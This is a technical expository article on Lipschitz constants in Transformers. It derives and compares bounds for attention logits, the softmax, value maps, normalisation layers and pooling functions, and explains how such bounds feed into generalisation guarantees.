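# Lipschitz bounds on attention logits, value maps and pooling, and what they show about how Transformers generalise

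## What a Lipschitz constant measures, and where logits, values and pooling sit in a Transformer

A Transformer is a neural network that takes a collection of tokens as input, such as the words of a sentence or the points of a scanned surface, and combines information across them using an operation called attention. A Lipschitz constant is a number that limits how far a function's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. Researchers want these constants for neural networks mainly for two reasons. If the constant is small, a slight change to the input cannot change the output much. Several theorems in statistics also turn a limit on the constant into a limit on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The constant of a whole Transformer is hard to find directly, so researchers usually bound the constants of a few parts and combine the bounds. The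 parts that matter here are the scores between tokens (attention logits), the function applied to each token before averaging (the value map) and the step that condenses all tokens into one output (pooling).

### Global and local constants

Let f be a function from vectors to vectors. In the definition that Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, use, f is Lipschitz continuous if some number L satisfies

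‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs u and v,

and the smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of f. The double bars stand for length, here ordinary Euclidean length. The word "every" makes this a global constant: it has to hold for inputs that no user would ever supply.

The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any real number into the range between −1 and 1, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because its slope at x is 1 − tanh²(x), which never exceeds 1 and equals 1 at x = 0. The exponential function has no Lipschitz constant. Its slope equals its own value and grows without limit, so for any L, some pair of large enough inputs changes the output by more than L times the distance between them. A step from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 1.7, while a step from 10 to 11 raises it by about 37,800.

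The exponential does have a Lipschitz constant if its inputs are no larger than some b, because its slope there never exceeds e^b. A local Lipschitz constant also restricts the inputs, and bounds how fast the output changes under small movements around one given input. For a differentiable function of one variable, it is the absolute value of the slope at that input. For a function of many variables, it is the spectral norm (the largest singular value) of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs. The global constant is the supremum of the local ones over all inputs. Some papers bound the change over a ball of chosen radius around an input, which is between the local and global cases. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) does this when it reviews results on attention.

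A Lipschitz constant also depends on the choice of distance. The one-row matrix (1, 1) has constant √2 in Euclidean distance, but 2 if we measure the distance between inputs by the largest change in any coordinate. Constants from different papers are comparable only when the papers use the same distances.

### Two rules, and what they overstate

The Jacobian of the linear map x ↦ Wx is W at every x, so the map's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W. Adding a fixed vector to the output doesn't change this constant.

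The second rule is that when g is applied after f, the constant of the composition is at most the product of their constants. This is because f stretches the gap between two inputs by at most its constant, and g then stretches the result by at most its own. Applying this rule layer by layer gives the most common bound for a network, which is the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices, provided the functions between them have constant 1. When functions are added, the constant of the sum is at most the sum of their constants. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so if the layer has constant L, the combination has constant at most 1 + L.

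Both the product and the sum are upper bounds, and the product can be far too high. Take a two-layer network that multiplies its input by W₁, applies the ReLU function (which replaces negative numbers by zero and has constant 1), and multiplies by W₂. Suppose W₁ triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, while W₂ does the reverse. Each matrix has spectral norm 3, so the product rule gives 3 × 1 × 3 = 9. An input (x₁, x₂) with positive coordinates becomes (3x₁, x₂) after the first layer, is unchanged by ReLU, and becomes (3x₁, 3x₂) after the second layer. The whole network triples positive coordinates and sets negative ones to zero, so its true constant is 3. The constant could reach 9 only if both matrices tripled the same direction, but here they triple different coordinates.

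Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, attribute much of the excess in deeper networks to this misalignment. The product is exact only if each activation maps the direction one matrix stretches most onto the direction the next matrix stretches most. In an idealised case, with wide layers, random directions and one dominant singular value per matrix, they find that the product is too large by a factor of at least about π per activation layer, or roughly 100 for five linear layers. They also trained small networks with two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search comes close to the true constant. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6; with ten layers, the figures were 19,248 and 17.1.

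Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. For three layers, even approximating it within any fixed factor is NP-hard, according to the results that *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) collects and extends. The product bound remains in use because it takes little computation. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular bound for large networks, and adds that it overestimates the constant partly because it doesn't use the fact that the slopes of ReLU and tanh stay between 0 and 1.

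The largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over a sample of inputs gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed both bounds for a toy classifier with two-dimensional inputs. The lower bound was 136 on the training points and 144 on a dense sample of a million points, while the product gave an upper bound of 389. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. They argue that the lower bound is the informative one. For ResNet18, a smaller relative, they blended the images with the largest Jacobian norms and found that the norms rose by less than a factor of two. This is decent evidence about typical data, but an unsampled input could have a larger norm, so proving a limit for all inputs still requires the upper bound.

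### One attention layer, step by step

Alokhina and Li (2025), in *From Small to Large*, write the Transformer in a general form that keeps logits, values and pooling separate. The input has n tokens, and token i has a hidden state, the vector hᵢ. Before the first layer, hᵢ is the token's features, such as the colour of a point. Each layer does the following.

1. For every pair of tokens, a logit function takes hᵢ, hⱼ and a relative positional encoding pᵢⱼ and returns one number, the attention logit sᵢⱼ. The encoding describes how the two tokens relate. For points in space it can be the displacement between them, and for the nodes of a graph it can be the chance that a random walk leads from one to the other.
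2. The softmax turns the logits of token i into attention weights: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ). They are positive and sum to one over j.
3. The value map v, the same for every token, turns each hⱼ into a value v(hⱼ).
4. The new hidden state of token i is the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼ v(hⱼ).

After K layers, the model averages the hidden states of all tokens and passes this mean through a pooling function, which gives the output.

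Suppose a token has logits 0 and ln 3 towards two tokens whose values are the numbers 2 and 6. The exponentials are 1 and 3, so the weights are ¼ and ¾ and the average is 5. If the values shift by at most d while the weights stay fixed, the average shifts by at most d, because the weights sum to one. The effect of a shift in the logits depends on the values. Raising the second logit by another ln 3 changes the weights to 1/10 and 9/10 and the average to 5.6, but if both values had been 6, the average would not have changed. So a Lipschitz bound on the logit function limits how much the output can change only when combined with a limit on how far apart the values are. Luo and colleagues show that the softmax itself has a Lipschitz constant of ½, where earlier papers had given 1, so it does not amplify changes in the logits.

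In a standard Transformer, the general functions correspond to familiar matrices and layers.

| General form | Standard Transformer | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Logit function | Query matrix Q and key matrix K: the dot product of hᵢQ and hⱼK, divided by √d, where d is the length of those vectors | L_logit |
| Value map | Multiplication by the value matrix V | L_v, the spectral norm of V |
| Pooling function | Output head: the last layer or layers, which turn the mean vector into class scores | L_pool |

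The dot-product logit in the first row multiplies two hidden states together, so doubling both quadruples the logit, and the slope grows with the size of the states. If no hidden state is longer than B, the logit function has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2 · B · ‖QKᵀ‖ / √d, where the bars now denote the spectral norm. Without such a limit, neither the logit function nor dot-product attention as a whole has a finite Lipschitz constant. Alokhina and Li assume that L_logit is finite, so their results apply to a standard Transformer only when its hidden states are bounded.

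Real models also run several attention operations, or heads, side by side. In the usual arrangement, described by Kim and colleagues, each head has its own query, key and value matrices, and a further matrix multiplies the joined results. (An attention head is unrelated to the output head in the table.) Since averaging is linear, we can apply the relevant block of that further matrix to the values before averaging and count it as part of the value map. Alokhina and Li leave out residual connections and extra linear layers for simplicity and state that their results extend to them. By the sum rule, though, a residual connection raises a layer's bound from L to 1 + L, so the bound for a stack of such layers cannot fall below 1, however small the value matrices are.

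If no token's vector moves by more than d, mean pooling moves their average by at most d. The mean therefore contributes a factor of 1, and L_pool only has to cover the function that comes after it. Some models pool with a sum or a maximum instead, which can change this factor.

### The generalisation gap, and why one model is not enough

A model's training loss is its average loss over the m examples it learned from, and its expected loss is its average loss over new examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is the expected loss minus the training loss.

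If we choose a model before seeing the data, the gap between its expected loss and its training loss is easy to bound. The training loss is then an average of m independent draws, and for losses between 0 and 1, the chance that the expected loss exceeds it by ε or more is at most exp(−2mε²). With ten examples and ε = ½, this bound is about 0.7 per cent.

Training violates the premise because it picks the model by its performance on those same examples. Imagine 1,024 models that answer yes-or-no questions by independent coin flips, and a training set of ten questions. Each model has one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 63 per cent. When that happens, a procedure that keeps the best scorer selects a model with no training errors and an expected error rate of one half on new questions.

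The standard remedy is to require the gap to be small for all candidates at once. The chance that at least one of N models has a gap of ε or more is at most N times the bound for a single model. For the coin-flippers with ten questions, this gives about 6.9, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. With 100 questions, the same formula gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The bound can therefore be informative even for a large set of candidates, if there are enough examples.

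A Transformer's weights are real numbers, so there are infinitely many candidate models and a bound can't rely on counting them. Alokhina and Li instead bound the largest gap over a hypothesis class, the set of all models that the bound must cover. Their class contains every K-layer Transformer whose logit functions, value maps and pooling function have Lipschitz constants no greater than L_logit, L_v and L_pool, and whose positional encoding also meets certain conditions. Such limits can make an infinite class manageable, because when similar models are guaranteed to give similar outputs, a finite number of representatives can stand in for all of them. That number, called the covering number, replaces N.

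The bound in such a theorem describes the worst member of the class, so the model that training finds may generalise far better, and a loose bound is no evidence that it generalises poorly. One also has to fix the class's limits before looking at the data. Inserting constants measured on a trained model requires an additional argument, usually one that covers a series of classes with growing limits.

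### Change in the input, the parameters or the number of tokens

So far the input has varied while the network stayed fixed. This is the case that matters for robustness, where an attacker alters the input but not the weights. Papers on generalisation often use "Lipschitz constant" to mean something else, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

The model f(x) = w · x, with one weight w = 0.01 and inputs of size up to 1,000, has a Lipschitz constant of 0.01 as a function of the input and 1,000 as a function of the weight. A small change in the input therefore barely changes the output, but the same change in the weight can change it a lot. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders* (2026), which studies Transformers that recover messages from a noisy channel, uses constants with respect to the weights and derives one for each weight matrix. For the last matrix, the constant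 is at most the length of the hidden vector that the matrix multiplies, which is itself at most a product of limits on the earlier matrices and on the input. Such constants determine how finely one has to cover the space of weights, but they don't limit how much an attacker can change the output by altering the input.

Measuring a change in the number of tokens requires a notion of distance between inputs of different sizes, since one cannot subtract an input with 500 tokens from one with 800. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) supplies several, which suit different tasks. In the one closest to attention, repeating every token the same number of times doesn't change the input, so only the proportions matter and an input becomes a distribution of tokens. The distance between two inputs can then be the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that mass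 must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The sets {0, 1} and {0, 0, 1, 1} are at distance zero. The distance between {0, 1} and {0, 1, 1} is 1/6, because a sixth of the mass has to move from 0 to 1. The mean also changes by 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3, which is consistent with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The sum, however, changes from 1 to 2 between {0, 1} and {0, 0, 1, 1}, even though the distance between them is zero.

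Levin and colleagues prove that a model with a Lipschitz constant in such a common space is stable under small changes to an input and consistent across sizes. Its outputs on a small and a large input differ by at most the constant times the distance between the inputs. Attention can fit this scheme. *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling* (2026) treats it as a function of one token and of the distribution of all tokens, with a separate Lipschitz constant for each if the tokens stay within a bounded region.

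Adding tokens to each input is also different from adding training examples. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) tracks the number of documents and the length of each document separately. Alokhina and Li's bound has one term that shrinks as m grows and others that shrink as n grows, so increasing n cannot make up for a small m.

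## Proofs about one attention layer: how far its output can move

Changing the input to an attention layer changes both the values it averages and the attention logits, which determine the weight each token receives. Proofs usually bound these two effects separately and add the bounds. The effect on the values is easy to bound, but the effect on the weights is harder and is why standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

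### The logit path and the value path

Suppose every hidden state hⱼ moves by at most ε, to ĥⱼ, and every positional encoding moves by at most η. Write aᵢⱼ for the attention weights before the change and âᵢⱼ for those after it. The output of token i then changes by

Σⱼ âᵢⱼ v(ĥⱼ) − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ v(hⱼ) = Σⱼ (âᵢⱼ − aᵢⱼ) v(hⱼ) + Σⱼ âᵢⱼ (v(ĥⱼ) − v(hⱼ)).

The first sum on the right is the logit path, which multiplies the old values by the change in their weights. The second is the value path, which averages the changes in the values using the new weights. Each value changes by at most L_v · ε, so the value path contributes at most L_v · ε.

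The logit path takes four steps, which follow a proof in the appendix of Alokhina and Li.

1. Each logit depends on two hidden states and one encoding, so it changes by at most δ = L_logit · (2ε + η). (Here L_logit refers to the sum of the three distances, not to the Euclidean distance between the joined vectors.)
2. The exponential of each logit therefore changes by a factor between e^(−δ) and e^δ. So does the sum of exponentials in the denominator of the softmax, and each weight changes by a factor between e^(−2δ) and e^(2δ).
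3. The change in a weight is then at most (e^(2δ) − 1) · aᵢⱼ. Since the weights sum to one, the changes add up to at most e^(2δ) − 1.
4. If no hidden state is longer than B, and the value map sends the zero vector to itself, no value is longer than L_v · B. The logit path contributes at most (e^(2δ) − 1) · L_v · B.

Together the two paths give L_v · [(e^(2δ) − 1) · B + ε]. Alokhina and Li then replace the exponential by a straight line. As long as δ is at most ½, e^(2δ) − 1 is at most 4δ, and the bound becomes

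L_v · [4 · L_logit · B · (2ε + η) + ε].

If L_logit = L_v = B = 1 and every hidden state moves by up to 0.05 while the encodings stay fixed, then δ = 0.1. The linearised bound is 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, and the exponential bound is about 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27.

The lemma in the appendix merges the two terms into a single product, 8 · L_v · L_logit · B · (2ε + η), which gives 0.8 in this example. The version in the body of the paper has ε in place of 2ε and gives 0.4, but the appendix proof doesn't yield that smaller constant. The merged form also fails when L_logit is near zero. If all logits are constant, the layer takes a plain average. When the value map is the identity, shifting every token by ε shifts that average by ε, but the merged bound would be zero. Keeping the value term separate is safer.

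The output moves much less than 0.27 in a simple example where the tokens are the numbers 0, 0.9 and −0.9, the logit is the product of two tokens, and the value of a token is the token itself. All the constants are 1 as long as the tokens stay between −1 and 1. If all three tokens increase by 0.05, the output of the first one moves from 0 to 0.077. The value path accounts for 0.05 and the logit path for 0.027.

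Step 4 makes the bound looser than necessary because it uses the lengths of the values, when only their spread matters. The weights sum to one before and after the change, so their changes sum to zero, and subtracting the same vector from every value does not change the logit path. We can therefore replace L_v · B with the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the values.

The same reasoning applies to two tokens of the same input. Both average the same values, so their outputs differ only through their attention logits. Alokhina and Li use this to track how smoothly hidden states vary from token to token in a stack of K layers.

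### How sensitive the softmax is

The softmax bound in Step 2 is crude because it allows for the numerator and denominator moving in opposite directions by the full amount. The Jacobian of the softmax allows a sharper estimate. For attention weights x₁, …, xₙ, its entries are xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on the diagonal and −xᵢxⱼ elsewhere.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the constant of ½ holds in every p-norm, a family of distances that includes Euclidean distance, the sum of absolute changes and the largest single change. The absolute entries in row i of the softmax Jacobian add up to 2xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), which is at most ½. The matrix is symmetric, so its columns obey the same limit. The largest row sum is the constant for the largest single change, and the largest column sum is the constant for the sum of absolute changes. Since both are at most ½, an interpolation theorem gives the same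 limit for all other p-norms.

The softmax's Euclidean Lipschitz bound of ½ is the smallest possible. With two tokens of equal weight, every entry of the Jacobian is ¼ or −¼ and its spectral norm is exactly ½. With more tokens, the norm can get arbitrarily close to ½ but never reaches it, because the softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. In Nair's numerical example, which has two logits at 0 and eight at −20, a tiny shift in the logits changes the weights by 0.49999995 times the size of the shift. This rules out the value of ¼ reported in an earlier paper.

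A sharper bound comes from Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*. If x₁ and x₂ are the two largest attention weights, the spectral norm of the Jacobian is at most

x₁ · (1 − x₁ + x₂).

Their proof starts from the largest eigenvalue λ and its eigenvector y. For coordinate i, the eigenvalue equation is (xᵢ − λ) · yᵢ = ⟨x, y⟩ · xᵢ, where ⟨x, y⟩ is the dot product. Summing over all coordinates shows that the entries of y sum to zero. By a classical theorem on eigenvalues, λ lies between x₂ and x₁. If we choose the sign of y so that ⟨x, y⟩ isn't negative, then y₁ is positive and no other entry is. Since the other entries sum to −y₁, ⟨x, y⟩ is at least (x₁ − x₂) · y₁. Substituting this into the equation for the first coordinate gives the bound.

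For two equal weights of ½ the formula gives ½ · (1 − ½ + ½) = ½, the worst case. For one-hot attention, where a single token has all the weight, it gives 1 · (1 − 1 + 0) = 0, because the largest logit exceeds the others by so much that a small shift can't change the result. For uniform attention over n tokens it gives 1/n, which is small for large n because a shift in one logit only rescales a weight that is already tiny.

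In the uniform case, the 1/n ratio is measured in Euclidean distance, so a small change in the weights can still move a sizeable share of the total weight. If 100 tokens have equal weights, and half of the logits rise by 0.1 while the rest fall by 0.1, each weight changes by about 0.001. In Euclidean distance, the logits move by 1 and the weights by only about 0.01, which matches the 1/n ratio. But the total weight of the raised half goes from 0.50 to about 0.55, which can matter a good deal if the two halves have different values.

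For the logit path, it is more natural to measure the logits by their largest single change and the weights by the sum of their absolute changes. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) gives an exact local formula for this pairing and points out that constants from the two settings can't be ranked directly. We can also work out by hand that the worst shift raises one group of logits and lowers all the others, and that if the raised group holds a share P of the weight, the sensitivity is 4P(1 − P). This is still small for one-hot attention, but uniform attention over an even number of tokens now gives the maximum, 1.

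Since 4P(1 − P) never exceeds 1, the changes in the weights add up to at most δ, and we can replace e^(2δ) − 1 in step 3 with δ. In the example with ε = 0.05, the bound falls to 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, a little over half the exponential bound.

### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

The bounds above need a finite L_logit, which the dot product lacks when token vectors can be arbitrarily long. Kim and colleagues proved that the whole layer then has no finite Lipschitz constant either. This needed a separate proof because the layer's output is an average, in which the steep parts could have cancelled.

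The idea is visible when tokens are single numbers and the query, key and value matrices all equal 1. The logit from token i to token j is xᵢxⱼ, and the output of token i is the average of all tokens under its attention weights. Its derivative with respect to xᵢ has three terms, because token i plays three roles:

Var + aᵢᵢ · (xᵢ − mean) · xᵢ + aᵢᵢ,

where the mean and the variance are those of the tokens under the attention weights of token i. The first term comes from its role as a query. If xᵢ rises by a small amount t, its logit towards token j rises by t · xⱼ, so weight shifts from small tokens to large ones, and the average rises at a rate equal to the variance. The second term comes from its role as a key, which affects only its logit to itself. The third is its direct contribution as a value.

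When xᵢ = 0, all its logits are zero, so its attention is uniform and the second term disappears. The derivative is then the ordinary variance of the tokens plus 1/n. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the variance is 200/3, or about 67, and adding ⅓ gives a derivative of 67. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 0.67, as this predicts. For the tokens 0, 100 and −100, the derivative is about 6,667. Since we can spread the other tokens as far apart as we like, no number L can serve as a Lipschitz constant.

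The derivative grows with the square of the spread because the distance of 10 enters twice, once through the logits (the keys are far apart) and once through the average (the values are far apart). The softmax is not the cause, since its Euclidean constant at three equal weights is only ⅓.

In more than one dimension the variance becomes a covariance matrix, and the same argument holds in every p-norm. Using several heads doesn't make the layer Lipschitz, since the output combines them linearly. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't either. If the query matrix has full rank, some token's query is exactly zero once the bias is added, and the proof can start from that token instead of from 0. Kim and colleagues suggest that the effect may make training unstable when some tokens are close to zero and others are large.

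The output itself can't grow in the same way. With tokens 0, 10 and −10, it stays between −10 and 10, so the steep slope near zero soon flattens. Moving the first token to 0.1 brings its output to 5.8, and moving it to 1 brings it almost to 10. Bounding the tokens is therefore enough to restore a finite Lipschitz constant, and the alternative is to change the logits.

### L2 attention

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product by a negative squared distance. In their L2 attention, the logit from token i to token j is

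−‖xᵢW_Q − xⱼW_K‖² / √d,

where d is the length of the query vectors, and W_Q and W_K must be the same matrix. With tokens 0, 10 and −10 and a matrix equal to 1, the first token now gives each of the others a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. It attends only to itself, and the derivative falls from 67 to about 1.

Their proof turns this into a statement about all inputs. In coordinates rescaled so that the logit is simply minus the squared distance, let c be the largest possible average squared distance from token i to the other tokens, weighted by attention. A very distant token contributes almost nothing, because its weight shrinks exponentially while its squared distance grows only polynomially. Token i, meanwhile, is at distance zero from itself and always adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. The worst arrangement puts all the other tokens at the same moderate distance, and there c satisfies

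c · e^(c + 1) = n − 1.

This gives c ≈ 0.46 for three tokens, 2.6 for a hundred and 4.4 for a thousand. These weighted distances replace the unbounded variance in the Jacobian.

The tied matrices are essential because they put each token's query at distance zero from its own key. If W_Q = 1 and W_K = 2, the tokens 10 and 0 have keys 20 and 0. The first token's query is 10, which is at distance 10 from both keys, so the weights are equal. If the second token moves slightly, the output of the first moves in the opposite direction about 100 times as far. With tokens 100 and 0, the factor is about 10,000. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so large distances do not prevent this sensitivity when all of them are large together.

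For one head with tied matrices, the resulting Euclidean constant is at most

√n · (4c + 1) · ‖W_Q‖² / √d,

before multiplying by the norms of the value and output matrices. (The head in this theorem includes an extra multiplication by W_Q W_Qᵀ / √d, which the proof needs.) For n = 100, the factor √n · (4c + 1) is 115. If one measures inputs and outputs by their largest coordinate instead, the √n disappears and the bound grows roughly like log n.

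Kim and colleagues tested how tight the bounds are by searching for inputs with the largest Jacobian norm, using 100 to 1,000 one-dimensional tokens. In the largest-coordinate distance, the largest norms they found grew logarithmically, like the bound, but stayed below it by a roughly constant amount. In Euclidean distance, the results were noisier but also suggested logarithmic growth, so the factor √n in the bound may be an artifact of the proof. They introduce that factor when they combine the bounds for single tokens as if every token responded most strongly to the same change.

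### How normalisation layers limit the tokens

Most Transformers keep the dot product, so their attention layers have a finite Lipschitz constant only if the length of each input token is at most some limit R. Kim and colleagues saw two difficulties with relying on such a limit. A finite constant may still be large, and because each layer receives the output of the previous one, R could differ from layer to layer and depend on everything that came before.

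*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) points out that normalisation layers remove the second difficulty. One common type, RMSNorm, divides each token by its length, then multiplies it by √D, where D is the number of coordinates, and by a learned factor for each coordinate. No output token is therefore longer than √D times the largest learned factor. The other common type, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first and adds a learned vector at the end, so the length of that vector must be added to the limit. In both cases R depends on learned parameters but not on the input.

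Attention receives normalised tokens both in older Transformers, which normalise after each residual connection, and in newer ones, which normalise before each attention layer. For tokens with 768 coordinates, as in BERT and GPT-2, learned factors of 1 give R = √768, or about 27.7. One can also absorb the learned factors of RMSNorm and √D into the query, key and value matrices, and then treat every token as having length 1. The layer is just as sensitive, because the matrices become larger by the same amount.

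Normalisation limits R, but it has a Lipschitz constant of its own, which very short tokens make large. If a token with 768 coordinates and length 0.01 moves by 0.02 to the opposite point, the output of RMSNorm without a safeguard reverses direction. It moves by about 55, or 2,770 times as far as the input. Implementations usually add a small number κ to the variance before taking the square root, which caps the effect. Kim and colleagues proved that LayerNorm with this safeguard is Lipschitz, with a bound proportional to 1/√κ. For κ = 10⁻⁵ that factor alone is about 316. Bounds on attention over tokens of length R don't account for this stretching, so a bound on normalisation and attention combined must include it.

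### Bounds for tokens of limited length

Dot-product attention has a local Lipschitz constant at every input. The review by Luo and colleagues collects several explicit bounds on it, which typically grow with the number of tokens and their norms. To compare these bounds, we write A for the logit matrix QKᵀ/√d and t for R² · ‖A‖, where R is an upper bound on the token norms. No logit is then larger than t in absolute value.

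Castin and colleagues proved two bounds. In the first, the Lipschitz constant of one head on tokens of length at most R is no more than

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(t² · (4n + 1) + n),

which grows as the square root of n. The second follows from calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues. It treats the input as a distribution of tokens, so it doesn't contain n at all, but it is exponential in R²:

‖V‖ · (1 + 3t) · e^(2t).

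For masked attention, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the first bound tightens because n + 1 replaces 4n + 1. Yudin and colleagues later tightened the first bound for unmasked attention to ‖V‖ · √n · (1 + 2t). The table shows all four bounds for 100 tokens and a value matrix of norm 1.

| Bound for n = 100 | t = 1 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Castin and colleagues, growing as √n | 38.8 | 347 |
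| Castin and colleagues, masked attention | 24.6 | 175 |
| Castin and colleagues, free of n | 29.6 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Yudin and colleagues, growing as √n | 30 | 210 |

When t is 1, the bound without n is smaller than the first bound for sequences of 59 tokens or more. When t is 10, it is smaller only for sequences longer than about 2 × 10¹⁷ tokens. Trained models are even further from the range where the bound without n is useful, since Castin and colleagues put a closely related quantity at 10² to 10³ for BERT and GPT-2. At t = 100, the bound without n has 90 digits.

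The √n depends on how the token movements are combined. Castin and colleagues measure total movement as the square root of the sum of the squared token movements. Suppose every token attends only to token 1, and only token 1 moves, by ε. The input then moves by ε, but each of the n outputs also moves by ε, so the total output movement is √n · ε. This factor comes from the value path, so no property of the softmax could remove it.

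The factor of √n disappears if we measure both input and output by the largest movement of any single token, as Alokhina and Li do. With tokens of length at most R, the dot-product logit has L_logit = R · ‖A‖ and the values are no longer than ‖V‖ · R. Putting these into the two-path argument, with the sharper softmax step, gives a constant of ‖V‖ · (1 + 2t). That is 3 for t = 1 and 21 for t = 10, whatever the number of tokens. Switching to the other distance multiplies the constant by at most √n, which gives exactly the bound of Yudin and colleagues. For 100 tokens, a bound of 21 in one distance and 210 in the other can therefore contain the same information about the layer.

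Castin and colleagues also constructed inputs that are nearly as bad as the √n suggests. Suppose A has an eigenvalue −γ in some direction. Place one token at distance R in that direction and the other n − 1 tokens at distance R in the opposite direction. Each token in the crowd then has a logit of γR² towards the lone token and −γR² towards the rest of the crowd, so it gives the lone token a weight of

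1 / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−2γR²)).

With n = 100 and γR² = 10, this weight is almost exactly 1, so the outputs of the other 99 tokens follow the lone token, and the constant is at least √99, or about 9.9. The upper bound for a matrix with t = 10 is 210, which is larger by a factor of about 21 because of the term 1 + 2t. Some matrices don't allow this construction, and some inputs give a smaller constant. For example, if all n tokens are identical and V is the identity, the constant is 1.

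The same arrangement explains the exponential in the second bound. As the crowd grows, the lone token keeps at least half of the weight until n is about e^(2γR²), where √n equals e^(γR²). For γR² = 10, that is nearly 500 million tokens. The exponential is therefore a real feature of attention over arbitrary distributions, not an artefact of the proof, but the √n bound is the relevant one at ordinary sequence lengths.

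A third result from the same paper concerns very long tokens. If n tokens are all multiplied by a growing factor, then for almost every choice of tokens, each one ends up giving all its attention to a single token, possibly itself. The logit path's contribution to the derivative shrinks exponentially fast, and the local constant settles at no more than about ‖V‖ · √n. The exceptions, which include the example with a token at exactly 0, have zero volume in the space of inputs. The theorem only describes the limit as the scale goes to infinity. At any fixed scale, attention is steep in some regions of positive volume. For example, the tokens 0.001, 10 and −10 are not among the exceptions, but the derivative there is still about 67.

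### Using the actual attention weights

The bounds above know only the longest possible token and the norms of the matrices. They have to allow for the worst attention pattern, even if the layer never produces it. The main theorem of Yudin and colleagues takes the attention weights at a given input into account. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the tokens, P the matrix of attention weights, and g the largest spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian over all rows of P. The local constant at X is at most

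‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 · ‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · g).

The two terms correspond to the value path and the logit path. The value path contributes ‖P‖, which is 1 if every token attends only to itself or evenly to all, and √n if all tokens attend to the same one. The logit path contributes the product of how far a moving token shifts the logits, how strongly the softmax responds to that shift, and how far apart the values are. The factor of 2 appears because each token acts as both a query and a key. For g, we can use x₁(1 − x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two largest weights in each row.

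With 100 tokens, t = 10 and ‖V‖ = 1, the attention pattern makes a large difference. In the first case, all tokens point in nearly the same or opposite directions, so ‖X‖² is close to its maximum of nR².

- If every token gives itself a weight of 0.999 and spreads the rest evenly, g is about 0.001 and the bound is about 3.
- If attention is uniform, g is 0.01 and the bound is 21.
- If some token splits its attention evenly between two others, g is ½ and the logit path alone contributes 1,000.

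The bound that ignores the weights is 210 in all three cases, so the new bound is far better for the first two patterns and worse for the third. The new bound can grow in proportion to n, since ‖X‖² can. It is tighter when tokens point in different directions. For 100 tokens of length R at right angles to one another, ‖X‖² is only R², and even a token whose attention is evenly split adds no more than 10 through the logit path. When Yudin and colleagues compared the bounds on a large image Transformer, theirs was much tighter than the earlier ones.

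Because g is a maximum over rows, a single token whose attention is spread over several tokens determines the bound for the whole layer, even if every other token attends almost entirely to one. The bound also holds only at the input where it is computed. To cover every input within some distance, one needs the largest value over that neighbourhood, and the attention weights can change quickly inside it. The earlier bounds are cruder but hold for all tokens of length at most R.

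The dependence on g suggests that pushing attention towards uniform or one-hot patterns during training would make a layer less sensitive, and Yudin and colleagues built a regulariser called JaSMin on this idea. But g also appears in their bounds on the gradients of the query and key matrices. When g is close to zero, the layer barely responds to its input through the logits, and those gradients are also close to zero, which leaves almost no signal for changing the logits. The gradient of the value matrix doesn't contain g, so it needn't vanish.

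## Proofs and tests of pooling: mean, sum, maximum and attention

After its last attention layer, a Transformer has one vector per token, and pooling turns these vectors into a single one. The number of vectors can vary and their order often doesn't matter, so the Lipschitz constant of a pooling step depends on how we measure the distance between two multisets of vectors (sets that can contain the same vector more than once). In *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025) worked out the constants of common pooling functions for three such distances.

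### Three distances between sets

Let X contain the vectors (1, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 5), and let Y contain (1, 0), (5, 1) and (0, 7). One vector has moved by 1 and another by 2.

- The earth mover's distance gives every vector in a set an equal share of a total mass of 1. A third of the mass travels 1 and another third travels 2, so the distance is 1.
- The matching distance pairs the vectors of the two sets so that the distances within pairs have the smallest possible total, which here is 1 + 2 = 3. If one set is larger, each unpaired vector adds its own length.
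- The Hausdorff distance looks up, for every vector in either set, how far away the nearest vector of the other set is, and takes the largest result. Here it is 2, the distance between (0, 5) and (0, 7).

Between X and Y, the mean changes by 1, the sum by 3 and the coordinate-wise maximum by 2, so each pooling function matches one of the distances.

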